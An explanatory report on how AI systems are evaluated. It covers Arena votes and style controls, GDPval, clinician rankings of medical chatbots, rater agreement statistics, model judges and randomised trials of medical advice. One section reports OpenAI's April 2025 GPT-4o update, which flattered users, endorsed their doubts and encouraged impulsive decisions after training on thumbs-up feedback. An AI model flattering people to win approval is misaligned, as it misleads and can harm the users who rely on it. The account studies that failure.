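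The other complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The imbalance could matter because developers can train on the data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of Singh's co-authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

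Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, promises a public list of retired models. If developers tested a model anonymously before release, its score is now labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, and only models available to the public appear on the leaderboard. The new label is a better remedy for lucky scores than for Willison's objection.

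### Length, formatting and flattery

Voters on a public site rarely check facts, and they can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Surge AI, a data company with a commercial interest in the matter, claims that visitors skim for two seconds and that long answers with bold headers and bullet points win. This is probably exaggerated, but developers do tune models for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

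Statistical controls try to separate style from substance. The analyst adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry fit, such as the difference in length between the two answers:

log-odds(i beats j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + β(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here r is the logarithm of a model's strength, x is the length of its answer, and β is how strongly length sways voters, which the software estimates from all the votes at once. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a 100-point lead, and A's longer answers account for 60 of those points. The ranking that controls for length would put A 40 points ahead. Voters should then prefer A about 56% of the time when the answers are equally long.

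The method can take away credit that an answer deserves, for example when the answer is longer because it contains a warning that the reader needed. It also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Flattery is harder to measure than length because someone has to decide which compliments are undeserved. LMArena has worked on "sentiment control", which tries to separate tone and emotional resonance from helpfulness.

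The corrections also have to change with the setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the operators returned the search leaderboard to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. In May 2026 they began counting votes from contests that interrupt a visitor's conversation with a single model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

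### Comparison by professionals in GDPval

Experts are more likely than casual users to notice when a polished answer is wrong. OpenAI had experts judge outputs in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on a professional's real work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours and might produce a legal memo, a slide deck or a design file.

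For a subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with human work, and the human won the rest. Arora (2025) notes in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, do not include GDPval.

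The experts' written reasons are at least as informative as the percentages. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files visually, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Formatting is something to control for on Arena, but it is part of the quality of a report written for a client.

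The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model's style could have rated its output higher or lower for that reason. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence.

What the tasks leave out probably matters more. Each prompt supplied the full context, whereas professionals spend much of their day finding out what the client wants. Performance fell when the researchers gave the models less context. GDPval also excludes work that needs conversation with other people or a company's own software. A 70.9% score therefore measures performance on finished pieces of work, not the share of a job that a model can do.

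### Twelve clinicians and 100 questions

Experts can also compare AI systems with each other rather than with human work. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues examined whether specialized medical chatbots outperform general ones. They tested two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models.

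The researchers began with two benchmarks, the exam questions of MedQA and the physician-written criteria of HealthBench. After peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added 100 real questions that physicians had asked chatbots (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Twelve physicians ranked the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians judged each answer. The scores in the table come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

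| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | upper group |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | upper group |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | upper group |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | lower group |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | lower group |

The general models won on most individual questions as well as on average. The medical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search, which the researchers included because clinicians see it often.

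The makers of the medical tools objected. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing the contaminated benchmarks. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that the sample was limited and that nobody could reproduce it, because the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions.

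Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the physicians' comparison the most compelling part of the study, and it avoids the contamination problem. However, Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that an overall ranking favours the general models because they are more fluent and conversational. Blinding does not remove this possible bias, because physicians who don't know which model wrote an answer can still be influenced by its style.

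A later preprint using a similar method found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians, so the earlier, independent study deserves more trust. Still, the opposite results suggest that the choice of questions and criteria can determine which tool does better. Doctors also want different things from these tools. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

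### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had conflicting benchmark results, user ratings and expert opinions on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

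OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts before release, "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. OpenAI did not require any test for sycophancy before a launch. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

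OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

The third source was a group of experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, a practice that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

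OpenAI's testers felt a vague unease about the update, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the test had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the metrics.

The user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the update's training signals and then used the same kind of feedback to evaluate the result. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would be expected to pass the test, since the new ratings shared the bias of those in the training data.

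Another problem, according to OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment is pleasant on the first day, but someone who has had every bad idea praised for a month may feel differently or, worse, may not notice that the praise is indiscriminate.

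This case does not show that expert testers should always overrule the numbers. OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable their hunches are. But OpenAI could have treated their vague warning as a reason to look closer. If the testers had spent another day working out what felt wrong, they might have produced a specific test for flattery, and OpenAI would not have had to choose between numbers and a feeling.

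Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests look good.

### Preference, judged quality and benefit

A vote on Arena records which answer a visitor preferred. A rating from a GDPval expert or one of the twelve physicians is closer to a judgment of quality, because these raters have the training to spot a wrong dose or a missing clause. Neither kind of rating measures an answer's later effects, such as what a patient does after reading it.

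Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the medical systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman doubted that anyone expects reference material to do so. If he is right, the physicians' ranking may be adequate for choosing a reference tool. It is much less adequate for choosing a chatbot that advises patients directly.

Arena has started to use evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval or have to try again. These signs need as much care as ratings do. One score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that got things right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the formula in September. A download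 shows only that somebody wanted the file, which could still turn out to be useless.

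## Agreement and error among human judges

The experts in OpenAI's GDPval study agreed with each other 71% of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people labeling items at random will often agree, and almost always if nearly all their labels fall in one category. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance. Even high agreement on these measures doesn't show that the judges were right, which is now a practical problem because some AI systems exceed the knowledge of the people marking their work.

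### Correcting for chance

Suppose two judges read the same 100 dialogues between patients and the health chatbot. They mark whether the chatbot broke a rule in each one, such as by recommending a dose without asking what other medicines the patient takes.

| | B: violation | B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: no violation | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

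The judges agree on 90 of the 100 dialogues, mostly because so few contain a violation. Of the 20 dialogues that at least one judge flagged, they agree on only half. A judge who marked every dialogue "no violation" without reading them would match Judge A 85% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The calculation starts with how often the judges would agree if they kept their overall rates but handed out the labels independently of each other. Each judge flags 15% of the dialogues, so by chance they would both flag 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% and both pass 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance agreement, pₑ, is the sum of the two, 74.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the observed agreement, pₒ, covers:

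κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance is often large. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained annotators to answer yes-or-no questions about research papers. The annotators matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51.

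Kappa can also mislead because it depends on how common violations are. If violations were as common as non-violations and the judges still disagreed on ten dialogues, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. A low kappa for a rare violation may partly reflect its rarity, so publishing the whole table helps. Whether 0.61 is good enough also depends on the purpose. Both judges put the violation rate at 15%, which may be all the health service needs to know, but their labels are a poor guide to which dialogues broke the rule.

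Krippendorff's alpha covers cases that Cohen's kappa does not, such as five judges who each label only some of the dialogues. It can use any dialogue with at least two labels, and on a rating scale it can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the dialogues. For the two judges above, alpha is also about 0.61, below the conventional threshold of 0.80 that *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) applies to its own judges.

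### Disagreement as error or as difference of view

If two judges disagree because one overlooked the sentence in which the chatbot recommended a dose, the disagreement is an error. The usual remedy is training and clearer guidelines. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks on this. Their annotators labelled ten papers independently and went through the disagreements with the lead researchers, who rewrote ambiguous definitions. The annotators then labelled five more papers. Many teams also discuss the remaining conflicts until everyone agrees. Only the agreement before that discussion is evidence of reliability, because people who have to settle on one answer can always reach 100% agreement.

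Other disagreements are real differences of view. If judges differ over whether a joke is offensive, training may make them agree, but possibly only by getting them to adopt the view of whoever wrote the guidelines. Averaging their ratings can also hide the disagreement, since a joke that half the judges rate 1 and half rate 5 gets the same score as a joke that everyone rates 3. The alternative is to keep every label, along with some information about who gave it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) draws on two datasets about such differences: DICES, which covers the safety of conversational AI, and D3CODE, which covers what people in different cultures find offensive.

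Disagreement can also come from the item itself. The *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Human Evaluation of NLP Systems* (2024) describe a dataset for telling apart the closely related language varieties of four countries that were once part of Yugoslavia. Originally, one annotator gave each text one label. Researchers relabelled the dataset with annotators from all the regions and allowed several labels per text. This revealed which texts are ambiguous, which more training for the original annotator would not have done.

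It makes sense to treat disagreement among judges as error when they could look up or work out the answer, as with a drug dose or a sum, and to keep it in the results when the question is how people react to something or what they value. Many questions involve both kinds of judgment. Whether a reply to a medical question is harmful, for example, depends partly on medical facts and partly on how much risk a person thinks acceptable, so it may be better to ask judges about each separately.

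When it isn't clear whether judges disagree because of error or because their views differ, evaluators can ask the same people again a few weeks later. Judges who contradict themselves are adding noise, while stable differences between groups such as nurses and patients are probably real. But people also answer questions on which they have no view, and there is little point in preserving disagreement between those answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls them "non-attitudes" and recommends checking whether they change with the framing of the question.

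### Repeating published human evaluations

Good agreement among judges in one study does not guarantee that another team would get the same result. The ReproHum project set out to test whether human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP) can be reproduced, with 20 partner laboratories and more than 50 repeat experiments, according to the *ReproHum* page of CiTIUS, a project partner.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to repeat published human evaluations in NLP. The team started with 177 papers and kept 116 after removing unsuitable ones, such as those that were too expensive to repeat. Fewer than 5% of the 116 contained enough public information for a repeat. The team wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Often a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The team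 chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment they had selected, including cases where researchers had shown judges the wrong system's outputs or excluded participants ad hoc.

The team therefore changed its plan, standardising each experiment, correcting it where necessary, and having two laboratories run it. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. The variation in the table below is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples and averaged over the systems in each experiment. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good and those above about 30 poor.

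| What people judged | Judges (original; repeats) | Variation, original and first repeat | Pairwise rankings reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary was most and least informative | 7; 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which output was closest in meaning to the input | unknown; 120 and 120 | 4.8 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5; 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
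| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6; 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Which summary was better overall | 4; 4 and 4 | 43.5 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition contained errors | 2; 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The repeats fully confirmed the rankings in three of the six experiments. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the system that originally came first came last in the repeat. The readability scores fell by between half a point and a point on a five-point scale, but the order of the systems stayed the same.

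Across three years of repeat experiments, results tended to be more stable when there were more judges, fewer possible answers, and comparisons between outputs instead of separate scores. There were only a few dozen experiments and they differed in many ways, so these patterns don't prove that switching to comparisons would fix a bad study. The easiest judgments to reproduce may also be less useful. Checking a definition for factual errors gave some of the least stable results, but for a health chatbot, factual accuracy matters more than which summary people prefer.

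Despite these findings, many papers still report too little about their human evaluations. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer AI-written texts. Only about half gave the guidelines for the judges or explained why they measured the qualities they did. The reviewers counted a point as reported if a paper gave any information about it, so the share of papers with adequate guidelines is probably lower.

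### Annotators who use AI

Many studies recruit paid judges through online platforms, and some of these judges have an AI model do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise a text and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that 33–46% had used a language model.

How often survey participants use AI now seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They detected none among Prolific users whom they had asked not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who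 had really used AI, and they counted people who only used it to polish their own sentences. But the error would have to be very large to explain the difference between the platforms.

Researchers don't always catch or remove AI-generated answers from crowd workers. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-generated ones. Six of those 44 kept them in the data without special treatment.

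AI help does not always make labels worse. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at tasks such as identifying a tweet's topic. AI help does the most damage when the researcher wants people's own views. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) gives preferences between answers and judgments of toxicity as examples.

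Kappa and alpha do not protect against workers who use chatbots to produce their labels, and may even make the problem harder to see. If five workers paste the same dialogue into the same chatbot, their labels will probably agree very well. However, the evidence on AI use comes mostly from tasks with written answers. A worker who only clicks on the better of two replies saves less time by asking a chatbot, but also leaves fewer traces of having done so.

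### When the system knows more than its judges

Even diligent experts can mark a correct answer wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess so that they could grade without a model judge. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 right.

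Astra's first score was lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had contributed those problems. In every case, the expert's own solution contained a subtle error, and once the expert corrected it, Astra's answer was right. One weakness of this check is that the experts may have known what answer they were expected to find. Still, a flawed calculation would be unlikely to produce the same unguessable number by accident. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, it would have been harder to notice, because nobody would have had a reason to recheck a matching answer.

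*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale, examined 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the benchmark (for example, a wrong stored solution or an ambiguous question), 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the stored answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

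After the physicists removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on a different set of 116. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that the model had apparently failed, so they could not have found wrong answers that had received credit. The old scores were clearly too low, but the exact size of the correction is less certain.

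One remedy is longer review by better-matched experts. Ansari and colleagues assigned each problem to someone in the right subfield, who checked the question and the stored solution before assessing the model's answer. This is slow, and there are not always enough specialists. Ansari and colleagues could cover only 56 of 70 problems for one benchmark, CritPt.

In mathematics, a model can supply a proof that software checks step by step. In September 2026, OpenAI released such a proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Human judges then only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they care about, which a mathematician can do without being able to find the proof. A treatment plan can't be checked this way, because no software can derive from axioms what is best for a patient.

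Judges can also use AI to find items worth rechecking. After the final runs of TheoPhysEval, an automated analysis of the answers found two questions that had not fully specified their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues adjusted the grading to allow for both. Astra's disagreement with the stored solutions similarly led the experts to recheck their own work. But judges may start to defer to the AI, so it is safer for them to record a verdict before they see its objections, and to change it only for a reason they can check themselves.

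### Models as judges

Often a language model grades the outputs and no person reads them. As in HealthBench and ImpactBench, the model scores each answer against set criteria or picks the better of two answers. This method can grade thousands of answers overnight at low cost, but the evaluator has to show that the model's judgments are valid.

The standard check on a model judge compares its verdicts with people's on a sample. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 examples that model judges had also scored. On whether an answer was valid, kappa was 0.82 between the judge and the experts' combined label, and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The judge thus agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

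Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can make the model look better than it is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from several studies that good model judges match or exceed the agreement between people on subjective tasks. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) also found higher agreement between model and people than among people, but offers a statistical explanation. It compared the model with the average of three human ratings, and averaging removes some of each person's random error. If every rating, human or model, is an equal mix of true quality and random error, two people's ratings will correlate at 0.50, but a model no better than either of them will correlate at 0.61 with the average of three people. A fairer test would leave one person out of the average, then compare both that person and the model with it.

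In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared, the models matched the experts' choices 79–85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51. Part of the gap arises because the percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie. The judges' rankings also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

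Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick each position half the time. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time, yet it was the most consistent judge when they repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. An easy precaution is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

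Norman and colleagues found that the preference for long answers, a serious problem in 2023, had nearly vanished in all 21 models, though they used only one set of instructions. Models also tend to favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that attributes this partly to the model's familiarity with the text. If so, a judge from another company might share the preference. The same paper reports that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings more closely than one large judge. Many evaluators do not test for bias at all. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) names bias testing as the biggest gap in the medical studies it covers, which used a median of two human evaluators.

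When a model and human judges disagree, the model is not necessarily wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), a model scored AI agents' attempts to reproduce studies lower than the scientists who had done those studies. The scientists gave more credit for partial success because they knew how hard the work was. Neither standard is obviously wrong, and the evaluator has to choose one.

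Belz and colleagues used models to help decide between human studies whose results conflicted. In the experiment on scientific definitions, the original judges found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while the judges in the repeat study found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. The models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, which matched the original ranking of the systems. Belz and colleagues consider the original result more likely to be right, though they stress that the repeat study may simply have had unusual judges. Because the question was factual, having specialists check the disputed definitions would be more convincing than collecting another set of ratings.

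A model judge's agreement with people can show that it is a good substitute for them, but not that they were right. If Chandra and colleagues had used a model judge and validated it against their original solutions, the judge would have earned a better score by rejecting Astra's correct answers. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by testing judges on cases where they know the truth independently, such as questions from JudgeBench, or answers to which they have deliberately added an error. For matters of taste, there may be no such cases, and a model judge can at most predict what a particular group of people would say.

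## Controlled experiments with people using AI

Controlled experiments measure what people do with an AI system's help, whereas raters and judges assess answers that they don't have to act on. Researchers have run these experiments on medical advice, programming and laboratory biology. Three of the best-known trials found much less benefit than people had expected from benchmark scores, but all three tested models that are now more than a year old.

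### How the experiments work

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who uses the AI. If people chose for themselves, the chatbot's users might be younger or more anxious than everyone else, and nobody could tell whether the chatbot or these differences had changed the outcome. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, including differences that nobody thought to measure. The effect of the AI is then easy to estimate:

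effect = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI

The groups will still differ a little by chance, and small groups will differ more. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments.

The result depends heavily on what the control group, the people without the AI, uses instead. A chatbot may be better than no help but worse than a good website. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the usual comparisons in medicine: physicians against a model, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and a model alone against a model with physicians. None of these would show the health service whether patients do better with the chatbot than with whatever they use now.

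Many teams also preregister their experiments, meaning they publish their choice of main outcome and their planned analysis before they see the results. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A team that compares twenty outcomes can therefore expect about one significant result even if the AI has no effect. Preregistration makes it harder to present that result as the one the team was looking for.

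These experiments test a person and an AI system together, and the pair can do worse than the system alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

### Medical advice for the public

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial that Bean and Payne's team ran with 1,298 adults in the UK. It is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency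 department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

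The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

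The models did far better alone than when participants used them. When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The table shows at which steps the relevant conditions were lost when participants used the models.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
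|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost during the conversation, mainly because the models did not receive all the information in the scenario. A larger loss, of at least 34 points, came between the model's mention of a relevant condition and the participant's answer.

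The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. A participant who had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been scored correct about 69% of the time, so part of the loss reflects how few conditions people wrote down. But a patient at home also has to settle on one explanation, or at least one course of action.

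### What the transcripts added

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

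The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In one pair of transcripts, two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding on the brain. Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency, but the model may have been right to respond to that detail. It failed, however, to ask the first person whether the headache had come on suddenly.

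Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, and got narrow answers. One trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information to test the model's suggestions. In some conversations, the participant noticed a mistake and steered the model back to the right answer.

Reading 30 of the 1,800 transcripts is enough to suggest explanations, but measuring how common each one is would take a larger sample and a codebook. Still, this small amount of reading makes the results much more useful to a developer, because getting a model to ask better questions requires different changes from improving its medical knowledge.

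### Whether a benchmark could have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also looked for a test that was easier to run and would have revealed the same problem. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions, while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

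The high scores were clearly misleading about how well people would do. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because some scores rested on only six questions (tinnitus) or ten (bleeding on the brain), so one lucky answer could change them by 10 percentage points or more. The team also added these comparisons after preregistering the trial. A larger benchmark that tested whether a model asks for missing symptoms might have predicted people's results better.

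The participants were not ill, which is a limitation of the trial. They received £2.25 each and faced no consequences for choosing wrongly. A person with a real headache may describe it more carefully, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine may be enough.

Bean and colleagues sum up the trial on their project website by writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off not using them. The evidence supports this for naming conditions with those three models, but it shows no significant difference for deciding where to go for help, which matters more to a patient. The participants' opinions would not have revealed these results, since people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

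### Newer medical studies

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. More recent studies have found larger benefits, but mostly for people with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

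Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible answer, both of which the British participants struggled to do. The cases were also harder to solve without help. These differences could explain the better result even if the models were no better at conversation.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians answer cases unaided and then with a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain could have come from having a second look, since the study compared each physician's own two answers. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they changed their answer 64.3% of the time.

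The model's advice came with sources, and the physicians marked whether each source supported it. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice more often (77% compared with 34%), but they also resisted wrong advice far less often (35% compared with 92%). Citations may make bad advice more persuasive. But the physicians themselves decided whether the sources supported the advice, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. Randomly showing or hiding the citations would separate the two explanations.

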